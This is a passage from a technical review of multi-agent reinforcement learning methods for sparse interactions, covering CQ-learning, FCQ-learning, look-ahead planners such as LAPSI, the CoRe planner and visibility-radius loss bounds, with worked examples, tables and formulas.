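Without random moves, however, robots can get stuck. Kujirai found this in pursuit games, where agents try to surround a target. An agent steps aside in a dangerous joint state, leaves that state, and returns at once because its individual table still gives the same move as before. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, and it can't detect the problem from its rewards because each step gives the usual reward of −1. Kujirai's remedies were to detect the repetition directly or to let the individual values keep changing.

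When a collision is penalized no more than an ordinary move, two robots that block each other lose time, which lowers their total reward, but no single reward changes. CQ-learning therefore misses the interaction, just as it misses conflicts whose penalty arrives only several steps later. The 2011 version also tests only for decreases in reward, so it would not mark a place where a partner's presence helps, such as the cells next to the prey in Kok and Vlassis's experiment.

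Other signals could reveal some of these cases. Kujirai describes a method by Arai and Xu (2016) that monitors how undecided an agent is in each state. An agent acting alone should eventually settle on one action. If its preferences in a state keep fluctuating, another agent may be the cause, even if the immediate reward is always the same.

### From marked states to relative positions

CQ-learning has to discover each dangerous joint state separately. Two robots that have learned they can collide at one end of a corridor still need to collide several more times at the other end to learn the same thing there. To avoid this, De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé trained a neural network on the joint states that the robots had already marked. The network receives only the horizontal and vertical distance between the robots. For robots at (3,2) and (4,2), the input is (−1,0), and the same input describes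 any other pair of neighbours in a row. After training, the network could predict the risk of a collision in places where the robots had never met.

The result depends on how the network initially classifies distances it has no examples of. VUB's slides distinguish a "safe" and a "danger" initialisation. With the safe initialisation, the robots look at each other less but have to collide before they learn that a new distance is risky. With the danger initialisation, they start by watching each other almost everywhere and gradually learn where they can stop. This makes sense when collisions do serious damage and looking takes little effort, but distances the robots rarely experience may stay classified as dangerous for a long time.

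Relative positions also leave out walls and routes. Two robots on opposite sides of a wall may be only two cells apart, and the network will treat them like two robots in an open room. 2Observe has the same weakness, and here it loses some of the precision that CQ-learning gained by listing specific joint states.

### Transfer to new tasks

Since relative positions do not depend on the map, robots can learn about collisions in one place and apply what they learned in another. In *Transfer Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Vrancx, De Hauwere and Nowé trained two robots by having them move at random for 50,000 steps on an empty 5 × 5 grid with no goals. The robots had not first been trained alone. They lost 10 in reward for each collision and nothing otherwise. The learner grouped its rewards by the other robot's relative position and used a Friedman test, which shows whether any of several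 groups differs from the rest. It then marked the group with the worst rewards as dangerous.

A program called Ripper turned the marked states into readable rules. In one example, the rules covered exactly the positions in which the robots are at most two horizontal or vertical steps apart. Kok and Vlassis had used the same distance when choosing by hand where two predators should coordinate. The rules are slightly too broad, because robots in adjacent cells can collide only if one of them fails to move, for instance by walking into the edge of the grid.

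The robots took these rules and the Q-values for dangerous positions to new maps, where they had to learn the routes from scratch. Vrancx and colleagues compared these robots with ordinary CQ-learners over 2,000 episodes and averaged the results of 25 runs. The table shows the total number of steps.

| Map | Robots | CQ-learning | Transfer | Transfer, including training on the small grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
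| TunnelToGoal | 2 | 22,108 | 40,845 | 90,845 |
| ISR | 2 | 32,042 | 34,059 | 84,059 |
| CIT | 2 | 136,650 | 39,848 | 89,848 |
| TunnelToGoal 3 | 3 | 34,423 | 68,839 | 118,839 |
| ISR | 3 | 2,151,608 | 65,365 | 115,365 |

Robots with transferred knowledge had fewer collisions on every map. On the two-robot maps, the reduction ranged from 43% on CIT to 76% on TunnelToGoal. On both tunnel maps, however, these robots needed about twice as many steps as ordinary CQ-learners.

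Vrancx and colleagues attributed most of the longer routes on the larger maps to excessive caution. The robots moved away from each other in positions that the rules classified as dangerous, even when their usual routes would not have led to a collision. Ordinary CQ-learners rarely mark such positions, because they respond to actual collisions.

The large savings on CIT and on ISR with three robots should be interpreted cautiously. On both maps, the standard deviation of the CQ-learners' total was larger than its average, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of that average. With the extra training included, the advantage on CIT is about the size of its standard error and could be due to chance. The advantage on ISR with three robots is much clearer. The CQ-learners did very badly there for the first few hundred episodes but eventually caught up, so the transferred knowledge mainly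 helped the robots avoid a bad start.

The training is also easier to justify if the robots have many maps to learn, because they need to practise on the small grid only once and can then use the same rules everywhere. But they have to practise for long enough. After less training, the rules missed some dangerous positions, and the robots could not correct the rules later because they stopped testing for interactions once they moved to the new map. Vrancx and colleagues suggested that robots could start with the transferred rules and keep adjusting them, which would address both the missed dangers and the excessive caution.

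## Coordinating before the agents meet

Two robots that enter a long, narrow corridor from opposite ends will meet somewhere in the middle, and one will have to back out. By then they can no longer avoid the collision or the lost time, so they need to coordinate at the entrances, before anything has gone wrong. De Hauwere and colleagues call this a delayed coordination problem. CQ-learning tests immediate rewards, so it would mark the middle of the corridor as the place to coordinate, which is too late to be of much use.

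### Two passages

Robots with a complete model of their environment can make the same mistake. Melo and Veloso showed this with two robots and two narrow passages, one upper and one lower. The robots incur a penalty if they are in the same passage at once. Robot 1 can reach its goal equally fast through either passage, while Robot 2 has a much shorter route through the upper one.

Melo and Veloso first tried IDMG, a planner that Spaan and Melo published in 2008 and named after its model, the interaction-driven Markov game. Outside the interaction areas, an IDMG robot makes the move with the highest value in its individual MDP. Inside an area, the robots treat each step as a small game and play a Nash equilibrium of it. A robot's payoff for a joint action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the game that follows.

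Robot 1 therefore chooses as if it were alone, picking one of the two equally good passages at random. If it takes the lower passage, both robots reach their goals in 8 steps. If it takes the upper one, they arrive there together and Robot 1 has to make way, so it needs 10 steps while Robot 2 needs 8, for an average of 9. The expected average across trials is 8.5, and in 1,000 trials it was 8.485. A planner called LAPSI, which considers future meetings, sent Robot 1 through the lower passage every time, and the average was exactly 8.

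A loss of half a step is small, but it grows without limit as the passage gets longer. If making way takes $w$ extra steps, the average number of steps per robot rises by $w/2$ when the robots meet. They meet in half the trials, so the overall loss is $w/4$, which is 0.5 for two extra steps and 5 for twenty.

Looking ahead can help even if avoiding the other robot requires a detour. If the lower route were one step longer, an IDMG robot would always choose the upper passage and lose two steps making way for the other robot. A robot that anticipated the meeting would take the detour and lose only one step.

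### Planning around an assumed partner

Melo and Veloso's own planners take the approach that QueryPOMDP later adopted. Each robot assumes that the others see the joint state and follow a fixed policy, which reduces its problem to a POMDP where only the other robots' positions are hidden. The robot follows the resulting policy both inside and outside the interaction areas.

The robot learns something about the others' positions even when it sees nobody. Suppose Robot 1 is next to the doorway and estimates a 50% chance that Robot 2 is directly on the other side, a 30% chance that it is one cell further back, and a 20% chance that it is two cells further back. If Robot 2 were directly on the other side, Robot 1 would see it. Since Robot 1 sees nobody, the other two probabilities rise to 60% and 40%.

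This approach would work badly in most team problems, because the assumed policy usually differs from the real one and the predicted positions drift from the true ones. These errors do less harm when interactions are sparse, because a robot rarely needs to know where the others are unless it can see them.

The two planners differ in the policy each robot assumes the others follow. In MPSI (Myopic Planning for Sparse Interactions), each robot assumes that the others head for their own goals as if each were alone. In LAPSI (Look-Ahead Planning for Sparse Interactions), it assumes, as in QueryPOMDP, that they follow the best joint policy for robots with full information.

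Either assumption should solve the two-passage problem, because Robot 2 takes the upper passage under both. The difference matters when two robots stand on opposite sides of a doorway. Each MPSI robot expects the other to drive straight on, so both give way and lose time before they eventually cross. With LAPSI, both robots plan around the same joint policy, in which one goes and the other waits. At a symmetrical doorway, "Robot 1 first" and "Robot 2 first" can be equally good, so the robots must break the tie in the same way to agree on a policy.

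The table compares the planners on six of Melo and Veloso's ten maps, with the best joint policy under full information as a reference.

| Map | Reward: IDMG | MPSI | LAPSI | Best joint policy | Steps: IDMG | MPSI | LAPSI | Best joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 12.04 | 11.13 | 11.99 | 12.06 | 11.0 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| Map 2 | 10.67 | 10.16 | 10.95 | 11.11 | 13.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
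| Map 4 | – | 15.38 | 15.56 | 16.45 | – | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| CMU | 2.84 | 2.69 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 39.3 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
| Pentagon | 16.03 | 15.16 | 15.98 | 16.02 | 5.3 | 19.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| ISR | 14.17 | 13.94 | 14.00 | 14.41 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |

All three planners avoided all collisions. MPSI was the slowest on most maps, as expected when robots keep giving way. On Pentagon, its robots took an average of 19.7 steps instead of 5.4, but lost only about 5% of the reward. A few long stand-offs would explain both numbers. If 6% of the trials had run to the 250-step limit, the average would have risen by about 14 steps and the reward would have fallen by about 6%.

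LAPSI came close to the reference nearly everywhere, but so did IDMG, which never looks ahead outside the interaction areas. Anticipating meetings therefore brought little extra reward on these maps, except on Map 2. MPSI and LAPSI had a clearer advantage in computing time, which grew only linearly with the number of joint states. IDMG has to calculate many equilibria, and on the four-robot Map 4 it produced no result in a practical amount of time.

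Anticipation can also make robots too cautious. On ISR, robots that planned as if they were alone earned a reward of 14.3, more than robots using any of the three planners, although they collided in about four trials per thousand. The LAPSI robots avoided these collisions but took half a step longer on average, which reduced their reward by more than the collisions would have.

### How much the plan can lose

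No algorithm can solve every POMDP with an unlimited horizon exactly, so Melo and Veloso used an approximation. For each joint state $x$ and each of its own actions $a$, robot $k$ computes a long-run value $\alpha_k(x,a)$, called a generalized α-vector. With two robots, the values satisfy

$$\alpha_k(x,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{y \in I} P(y \mid x,a)\, \max_u \alpha_k(y,u) + \gamma \sum_{y_k} \max_u \sum_{y_{-k}:\; y \notin I} P(y \mid x,a)\, \alpha_k(y,u)$$

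Here $I$ is the set of joint states in interaction areas, $y$ is the next joint state, $y_k$ is robot $k$'s part of it, and $y_{-k}$ is the other robot's part. The reward $r$ and the probabilities $P$ already include the other robot's assumed policy.

The two sums differ in where the maximum is taken. The first covers the case where the robots will be able to see each other, so robot $k$ can pick the best action for each joint state. In the second, robot $k$ won't see the other robot, so it must pick a single action for all the positions the other might be in. The formula is still optimistic, because it treats the joint state as known one step later, when in reality a robot outside the interaction areas may not learn the other's position at all.

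Computing these values takes polynomial time. To act, the robot averages $\alpha_k(x,a)$ over the positions it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average.

The loss from this approximation depends on a quantity that Melo and Veloso call the dispersion:

$$\Delta_k = \max_{x_O} \left|\, \max_u \sum_{x_H} \alpha_k\big((x_O,x_H),u\big) - \sum_{x_H} \max_u \alpha_k\big((x_O,x_H),u\big) \right|$$

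where $x_O$ is the part of the joint state that the robot can observe and $x_H$ is the hidden part. The first term is the best total the robot can get with one action for all hidden positions. The second is the total it could get if it knew the position each time.

Suppose Robot 1 has to choose a passage, and Robot 2 could be heading for either one. Going up is worth 6 to Robot 1 if Robot 2 is also going up and 10 if it isn't. Going down is worth 10 if Robot 2 is going up and 6 if it isn't. Always making the same choice gives a total of 16 over the two cases, while choosing with knowledge of Robot 2's position gives 20, so the dispersion is 4. Not knowing another agent's position reduces a robot's reward only if knowing it would change what the robot does. If going down were worth 10 in one case and 9 in the other, and going up were worth 6 and 7, Robot 2's position would still affect the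 reward, but the dispersion would be zero because Robot 1 would go down either way.

Melo and Veloso proved that if the others really follow the assumed policy, the robot's loss is at most

$$\lVert V^* - V^{\pi_k} \rVert_\infty \le \frac{2\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \Delta_k$$

The left side is the largest difference, over all situations, between the best achievable value and the value of the robot's policy. The bound is zero in the two extreme cases. If interaction areas cover every joint state, nothing is hidden, so both terms of the dispersion are equal. If there are no interaction areas, the values don't depend on the other robot, so the same action is best wherever the other robot is.

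If the other agents do not follow the assumed policy, the bound needs a second term, $(\varepsilon_r + \gamma\varepsilon_P)/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_P$ are the largest errors that the wrong assumption causes in the predicted rewards and transition probabilities.

Even without this term, the bound is very loose. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.95, which makes the fraction in front of the dispersion equal to 722. The table compares the bound for LAPSI with its measured shortfall from the best joint policy.

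| Map | Bound on the loss | Measured shortfall | Reward of the best joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 3.683 | 0.067 | 12.059 |
| Map 2 | 5.717 | 0.161 | 11.108 |
| Map 3 | 6.436 | 0.136 | 13.837 |
| CIT | 20.792 | 0.002 | 11.128 |
| CMU | 44.586 | 0.016 | 2.840 |
| ISR | 44.406 | 0.410 | 14.407 |
| MIT | 32.704 | 0.057 | 6.705 |
| Pentagon | 21.369 | 0.040 | 16.016 |
| SUNY | 28.723 | 0.010 | 11.149 |

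On Map 1, the bound is 55 times the measured shortfall. On the six larger maps it exceeds the entire reward, so even robots that never moved would satisfy it. These comparisons slightly overstate how loose the bound is, because it has to hold for the worst situation, while the experiments always began from the same positions. But the bound also doesn't rank the maps correctly by shortfall, since CIT's bound is more than five times Map 1's and its shortfall is much smaller. One reason is that the dispersion adds up differences over all hidden positions, however unlikely, and larger maps have more of these positions.

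Melo and Veloso acknowledged that the bounds are loose and considered the dispersion itself the more interesting result. That seems right, because the dispersion identifies what makes hidden positions harmful, even if its coefficient is too large for practical use.

They also suggested choosing interaction areas by comparing the policy a robot would follow alone with the one it would follow as part of the best joint policy. Where the two differ, the robot's own position isn't enough to choose the best action. With two passages, this comparison could identify the point where Robot 1 has to choose between them, well before either interaction area. But it requires solving the full joint problem first, which sparse interactions are supposed to avoid.

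### Testing long-run results

Robots without a model have to discover from experience that a decision at the entrance leads to trouble later. De Hauwere and colleagues developed Future Coordinating Q-learning, or FCQ-learning, for this purpose. It uses the same approach as CQ-learning but tests long-run results instead of immediate rewards. The full paper appears in *Proceedings of the Adaptive and Learning Agents Workshop 2011*, edited by Vrancx, Knudson and Grześ.

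After training alone, each robot applies two tests while it learns with the others.

The first is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether a set of samples fits an expected distribution. Its statistic is the largest gap between two curves:

$$D = \max_v \left| F_n(v) - F(v) \right|$$

where $F_n(v)$ is the share of the $n$ samples that are at most $v$, and $F(v)$ is the share one would expect. The robot uses it to compare the Q-values of each cell, as they change during joint learning, with those it learned alone. If they no longer match, it starts to collect more data in that cell.

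Q-values are useful here because Q-learning carries later losses back to earlier states. To demonstrate this, De Hauwere and colleagues let a single robot learn a route, then sharply reduced the reward at the goal. The test first detected a change in the cell next to the goal, then in the cell before it, and so on back to the start. The change also shrinks with distance from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 10 at the goal lowers the value of a cell ten moves earlier by only about 3.5.

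This demonstration also shows why one test isn't enough. The robot was alone, so the change the test detected had nothing to do with other agents. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also assumes independent samples, but each Q-value is a small correction of the previous one, so the test's nominal error rate is unreliable. A false alarm at this stage does little harm, however, because it only makes the robot record some extra data.

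In the cells that the first test has picked out, the robot records the other robot's position and its own return, which is the sum of the rewards it collects from there until the end of the episode. It groups the returns by the other robot's position and applies a Friedman test. This test arranges the data in $n$ rounds with one return for each of $k$ positions, ranks the returns within each round, and compares the average ranks $\bar R_j$:

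$$\chi^2 = \frac{12\,n}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left( \bar R_j - \frac{k+1}{2} \right)^2$$

If the positions make no difference, the average ranks should be about equal and the result close to zero. If the difference is significant, the robot adds the joint states responsible for it to its table. The robot does not naturally encounter the positions in matched rounds, and De Hauwere and colleagues do not explain how it arranges its returns into such rounds.

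### When the order of arrival matters

In three of De Hauwere and colleagues' four test maps, the robots earn the full reward only if they enter a shared goal in a particular order. On TunnelToGoal, the goal lies behind a tunnel too narrow for overtaking, so the robots reach the goal in the order they enter the tunnel.

Suppose, for illustration, that Robot 2 receives 20 at the goal if Robot 1 is already there and 10 if it isn't. Robot 2 is two moves from the tunnel, and Robot 1 is slightly further away. If Robot 2 drives on, it receives the usual reward for every move except the last, which brings 10 instead of 20. A test of immediate rewards would mark the cell just before the goal. By then, Robot 1 is stuck behind Robot 2 in the tunnel and can't pass even if Robot 2 waits.

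FCQ-learning compares the returns from the earlier cell, where Robot 2 can still step aside. If Robot 1 could be in any of three positions, and the return is always lowest when Robot 1 is still on its way to the tunnel, that position has an average rank of 1. If the other two share second and third place equally, each has an average rank of 2.5, and the test statistic after $n$ rounds is $1.5n$. After four rounds it is 6, below the 99% threshold of about 9.2. After eight rounds it is 12, so Robot 2 adds the joint state to its table.

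The test uses only ranks, so a loss of 10 counts the same as a loss of 1 if the order within each round is unchanged. Returns also vary more than single rewards. If 50 moves remain and each reward varies independently by the same amount, the standard deviation of the return is about seven times that of one reward, so detecting a loss of a given size takes about 50 times as many samples. De Hauwere and colleagues' experiments were favourable in this respect because moves and rewards were deterministic, and only exploration and the other robots' behaviour caused variation.

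### What FCQ-learning achieved

The method adds few states even when it works. *Context-sensitive reward shaping for sparse interaction multi-agent systems* (De Hauwere, Devlin and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two agents that have nine local states each. One agent considers three positions of the other in its fourth state and two in its sixth, so it learns with 14 states instead of 81. The other agent needn't add the same states. If one agent detects a problem first and learns to avoid it, the other may never need to.

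The experiments compared FCQ-learning with independent learners, joint-state learners and robots that had Melo and Veloso's Coordinate action. Training lasted 20,000 episodes, with random moves 10% of the time. The results are averages over 50 runs.

On the nine-cell map, independent learners never found a collision-free policy, while joint-state learners quickly found one. Robots with the Coordinate action did not learn to use it in their starting positions, where they needed it. FCQ-learners collided at first, but as soon as they had collected enough samples, they stopped colliding and entered the goal in the right order. The results on TunnelToGoal were similar.

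The fourth map, Bottleneck, has a corridor that the robots must cross in opposite directions. Robots that meet in the middle can't get past each other with a single random move, and the independent learners did so badly that De Hauwere and colleagues could not report a result for them. The robots with the Coordinate action were given a hand-made list of the joint states in and around the corridor, but they still learned to check in the wrong places. FCQ-learners found shorter routes and earned more reward than all the others, including the joint-state learners.

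With three robots and 166,375 joint states, joint-state learners needed far longer to find a policy without collisions. FCQ-learners did better than joint-state learners, but worse than they had on the two-robot maps. De Hauwere and colleagues attributed the weaker performance to the rule used to update the added joint states. As in CQ-learning, that rule takes the value of the next state from the individual table.

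This is a bigger problem for FCQ-learning, because the loss it is meant to prevent occurs several steps later. Suppose Robot 1 is at the entrance of the corridor, and the first move inside brings the usual reward wherever Robot 2 is. The individual table has only one set of values for the first corridor cell, so the target for entering is the same whether Robot 2 is about to enter from the other end or has already left. If the individual values settle, the entries for "enter" in these two cases converge to the same number, and the robot has no reason to wait in one case and go in the other.

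So the tests look ahead to the end of the episode, but the values that guide the robot's response distinguish the other robot's position only one step ahead. The update rule alone doesn't easily explain the good result on Bottleneck. One possible explanation is that the values were still changing, since the joint entries start at zero and the individual values keep changing during joint learning.

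De Hauwere and colleagues chose this rule because a robot can't know beforehand whether it will have to coordinate on the next step, since that also depends on the other robot's move. This isn't convincing, because Q-learning updates a value after the move, when the robot can check. Kujirai's version of CQ-learning does check, and takes the next value from the joint table when the robot has to coordinate. The same change would probably help FCQ-learning more.

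A variant of FCQ-learning needs no solo training. It skips the first test and collects returns for every state and action, which takes more memory and computation, most of it used on irrelevant data. Its policies were about as good as those of the original version. A revised account, *Solving Sparse Delayed Coordination Problems in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé, 2012), described the techniques as the first to deal explicitly with delayed rewards in learning with sparse interactions.

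The 2016 article by De Hauwere and colleagues adds reward shaping, which speeds up learning by giving small extra rewards for progress. The designer gives the robot a rough plan, and each state on the plan has a potential $\Phi$ that rises with every step. A move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If the potentials of two neighbouring states are 8 and 12 and $\gamma = 0.9$, moving forward earns $0.9 \times 12 - 8 = 2.8$, and moving back loses 4.8. A robot can't gain from going back and forth, and shaping of this form leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. The new idea was to use different plans in different situations. A robot on its own follows a plan that leads to its goal, but that plan would be a bad one at a corridor entrance when another robot is coming. FCQ-learning detects such situations, so the robot can switch to a plan for resolving them.

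### Tracing a conflict to its causes

A robot's returns can differ even where it can't do anything about the difference. Halfway through the tunnel, Robot 2's return still depends on whether Robot 1 is ahead or behind, so the Friedman test can mark that cell even though the order is already settled. The dispersion is more selective because it is zero wherever the same action is best for every position of the other robot.

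In *Coordinated learning by exploiting sparse interaction in multiagent systems* (Yu, Zhang and Ren, 2014), agents collect statistics about conflicts to find the states where coordination is most necessary. They consider both what directly caused the miscoordination in the state where it occurred and how much each state in the environment may have contributed to the conflict. If two robots collide in the one-cell doorway, the direct cause would be that both entered from opposite sides one step earlier. In a long corridor, the direct cause of a head-on meeting lies inside the corridor, and finding the decision that mattered requires looking at earlier states too. This may be why the method considers both.

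Once the agents know where to coordinate, they learn how, treating different kinds of state transition separately. They have no prior knowledge of the environment's structure and observe it only locally. Because an agent often can't tell what the others are doing, the method uses optimistic estimates to guide learning. Optimism is common in team learning because it keeps an agent from abandoning a good action after a few bad results that another agent's inexperience may have caused.

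In their experiments, the agents earned a higher average reward than agents that did not coordinate, and the method needed far less computation than centralized learning. The results do not show how much of the benefit comes from tracing causes. *Multiagent learning of coordination in loosely coupled multiagent systems* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a later method in which agents estimate how independent they are, adjust the estimate as they learn, and use it to balance learning alone against coordinated learning. Two robots using this method learned to act together in some areas and alone in others, with near-optimal results on maps of different sizes.

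Local observation is hard to achieve when agents must coordinate early. Robots on opposite sides of the one-cell doorway are only two cells apart, and the interaction area has nine joint states. If the passage is ten cells long, a robot at one entrance needs to know about a robot eleven cells away, and the interaction area has 12 × 12 = 144 joint states. A short-range camera would be enough for the doorway but not for the passage, even if the robots had learned exactly where the danger begins. They would need a radio, a signal at the entrance or a fixed rule about who goes first.

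### When agents stop affecting each other

Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions* that methods that learn interaction states offer no guarantee of a good policy until they have marked every state, which amounts to solving the full joint problem. Their own planner, CoRe, is exact and looks ahead for the point after which agents no longer need to coordinate.

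Scharpff and colleagues' main example is road maintenance. Several contractors each have a list of jobs, and they pay a joint fine if they work on nearby roads at the same time and disrupt traffic. Each job happens only once, so when a contractor has finished its jobs near another's roads, the two can no longer incur a fine together. Scharpff and colleagues call two agents conditionally reward independent after a given history if every reward that involves both of them is zero from then on, whatever they do. The planner can then solve their remaining problems separately and still find the best joint policy.

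To detect such points, CoRe builds a conditional return graph for each agent. The graph contains the agent's possible local states at each step and the rewards for moving between them. It distinguishes another agent's actions only where they change the reward, and represents the rest with a wildcard. The graphs also give upper and lower limits on the total reward that can follow each joint action. If one joint action leads to a total reward between 13 and 16 and another to 12.5, the planner can drop the second without exploring it further.

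With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, CoRe solved about a quarter of the four-step problems with ten agents, while earlier methods had managed at most five agents. On a set of smaller problems, CoRe failed on 3.4% of those that the previous best method solved, while that method failed on 63.9% of those that CoRe solved.

CoRe assumes that every agent always sees the joint state. To measure how much this matters, Scharpff and colleagues built two-agent problems in which a delay becomes known one step after a job starts and leads to a fine unless the other agent reacts. Agents that saw only their own state lost about a third of the reward on average, and up to three quarters. CoRe also requires that agents affect each other only through rewards, so it can't yet handle robots that block each other's way. Scharpff and colleagues suggested that the graphs could include such effects if they are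 rare, but left this for future work.

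## How far away another agent can be ignored

Robots at opposite ends of a ten-cell passage need to see eleven cells ahead, but that number is specific to one map. In *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP*, DeWeese and Qu (2024) proved that, on any map, the largest possible loss from a team's limited sight shrinks exponentially as its range of sight grows. The proof relies only on the agents' top speed and the discounting of later rewards.

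### Two radii and a speed limit

In the Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP, all agents move in one space with a measure of distance, such as the number of moves between two cells. The model makes four assumptions:

- An agent moves at most one unit per step, and its movement depends only on its own local state and action.
- The team's reward is a sum of terms for single agents and terms for pairs. The term for a pair is zero if the two agents are farther apart than the dependence radius $R$.
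- Two agents can see each other and coordinate if they are within the visibility radius $V$, which is larger than $R$.
- Sight extends through chains. If A sees B and B sees C, all three form a group, even if A and C are too far apart to see each other.

The agents in a group know each other's local states and choose their actions together, but they know nothing about agents outside the group. The chain rule therefore assumes that agents can communicate, because B has to tell A about C.

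In a Dec-SIMDP, the designer lists interaction areas for each map. Here, the two radii replace that list on every map. If distance means the number of moves along open routes, two robots on opposite sides of a wall count as far apart. This avoids one weakness of 2Observe and of rules based on relative positions.

Because $V$ is larger than $R$, agents get some warning before they can affect each other. Two agents in different groups are more than $V$ apart. After $\delta$ steps, each has moved at most $\delta$, so they are still more than $V - 2\delta$ apart. They can't affect each other's rewards as long as this is at least $R$, which gives them a buffer of

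$$c = \left\lfloor \frac{V-R}{2} \right\rfloor$$

steps. For example, suppose that robots collide only if they are in the same cell, so $R = 0$, and can see five cells ahead. The buffer is two steps. Two robots that are six cells apart don't see each other, and after two steps they are still at least two cells apart. On the third step they could collide.

The doorway robots see each other from opposite sides of the doorway, two cells apart, so they have a buffer of one step. DeWeese and Qu made the buffer adjustable. They believe that having several steps of warning is the main reason they could prove stronger guarantees than earlier work on models such as the interaction-driven Markov game.

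Small groups also keep the tables small. If no group on a map of 100 cells has more than three members, the largest table covers at most a million joint states. If the agents are interchangeable, all groups of three can share one table.

### Three policies and what they can lose

DeWeese and Qu analysed three policies that need only the states of the agents in view. Under the Amalgam policy, each group follows the joint policy that would be best if no other agents existed. Under the First Step policy, each group plans only $c$ steps ahead, takes the first step, and then plans again.

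The Cutoff policy comes from a modified problem in which two agents that lose sight of each other never see or affect each other again, even if they end up in the same cell. Each group finds the best plan for this modified problem and follows it in the real one, replanning whenever another agent comes into view. The modified problem is easier to solve because, when a group splits, the planner can treat each part separately. It needs values only for joint states in which the whole group is connected, while the Amalgam policy also needs values for states in which the group's members have separated.

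The table shows how much each policy can lose compared with the best policy under full information. The losses are multiples of $r_{\max}$, the largest total reward or penalty the team can receive in one step. The last two columns use a discount factor of 0.95.

| Policy | Bound on the loss | $V - R = 20$ | $V - R = 178$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amalgam | $\dfrac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\gamma^{c+1}$ | 455 | 7.9 |
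| Cutoff | $\dfrac{2-\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\gamma^{c+1}$ | 239 | 4.2 |
| First Step | $\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{c+1}$ | 22.8 | 0.40 |
| Any policy with this range of sight, in the worst problem | at least $\dfrac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}\,\gamma^{c+2}$ | at least 5.4 | at least 0.09 |

The proof for the Cutoff policy has three steps:

1. Take any policy and apply it to both the real problem and the modified one. The rewards agree up to step $c$, because agents that have lost sight of each other cannot interact any sooner. The later rewards can differ by at most $\gamma^{c+1} r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in total.
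2. The best policy for the real problem therefore loses at most this amount in the modified problem, and the best plan for the modified problem does at least as well there.
3. In the real problem, a group changes its plan whenever somebody comes into view. Each change loses at most $\gamma^{c} r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, counted from that moment. Even if a change happens at every step, the discounted total is at most $\gamma^{c+1} r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$.

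Adding the two amounts gives the bound in the table. With a discount factor of 0.95, the coefficient of $\gamma^{c+1}$ is 420, with 20 from the first two steps and 400 from the changes of plan. Most of the bound therefore allows for agents that repeatedly lose and regain sight of each other, which is a real problem.

The lower bound comes from an example with two agents, one of which has to choose between two routes while the other is still out of view. The other agent could be in either of two places, and each place makes a different route the wrong one. After a wrong choice, the agents collide at every step from roughly the end of the buffer onwards. Because the first agent has never seen the other, it can't tell the two cases apart, even with memory or a better algorithm, so it chooses wrongly at least half the time in one of them.

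DeWeese and Qu describe all three policies as optimal up to constant factors. This holds if the discount factor is fixed, but only the First Step policy stays close to the lower bound as the discount factor approaches 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bound for the First Step policy is about 4 times the lower bound, compared with about 44 times for the Cutoff policy and 84 times for the Amalgam policy.

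### How much sight the guarantee requires

With a discount factor of 0.95 and a gap of 20 cells between the two radii, the buffer is ten steps and the decay factor $\gamma^{c+1}$ is about 0.57. Reducing it to 0.01 takes a gap of about 180 cells. The CMU map in Melo and Veloso's experiments has only 133 cells, so robots with that range of sight would see the entire map.

Some of the bounds are also uninformative at shorter ranges. No policy can lose more than $40\,r_{\max}$ here, because the total discounted reward lies between $-20\,r_{\max}$ and $20\,r_{\max}$. The Cutoff bound falls below that limit only once the gap reaches about 90 cells, and the Amalgam bound only at about 116.

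A corollary in the article gives the rate of improvement as $\gamma^{V}$, but the theorems support only about $\gamma^{V/2}$, because two agents can approach each other at twice the speed of one. The lower bound rules out the faster rate. At a discount factor of 0.95, agents must therefore see about 27 cells farther to halve the possible loss, rather than the 13 or 14 that the corollary implies.

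These distances are long because the theorem covers the worst case and treats distance only as delay. An agent out of view can matter no sooner than $c+1$ steps from now, and rewards that far ahead count for less. The theorem does not account for how rarely the agents actually meet. A higher discount factor also requires agents to see farther. At 0.99, reducing the decay factor to 0.01 takes a gap of more than 900 cells.

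In practice, a much shorter visibility radius can be enough. In one of DeWeese and Qu's simulations, with a discount factor of 0.9, two agents approach the same target from 24 and 25 cells away. Reaching it earns 100, but each agent loses 500 for every step the two spend within 20 cells of each other. With a visibility radius of 25, the Amalgam policy scored 6.74, compared with 8.85 for the best policy under full information. With a radius of 35 it scored 8.26, and with 45 it matched the best policy. The loss at a radius of 25 was 2.11, while the bound is above 70,000 because it scales with the collision penalty. Like Melo and Veloso's dispersion bound, it is much more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for predicting its size.

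### Penalty Jittering

Agents that can see only a short distance can get stuck permanently. DeWeese and Qu (2025) illustrated this in *Thinking Beyond Visibility* with two agents in a corridor, each able to see only one cell ahead. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 200 per step and the rightmost gives 50, while being in the same cell carries a penalty of 500.

The first agent already occupies the leftmost cell. The second, two cells away, can't see it and moves left towards the larger reward of 200. It now sees the first agent, so it follows the best joint plan and moves right. This puts the first agent out of view again, and because the second agent's policy depends only on what is in view, it turns back left. It repeats these two moves forever, and the team earns 2,000 in discounted reward, all of it from the first agent. With full information, the second agent would go straight to the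 rightmost cell and add another 405.

DeWeese and Qu call this Penalty Jittering. It resembles the loop Kujirai found when CQ-learning agents played pursuit games. Penalty Jittering mostly happens when agents are penalized for being close together. If closeness is rewarded, an agent that has stopped taking its partner into account has one less reason to turn back.

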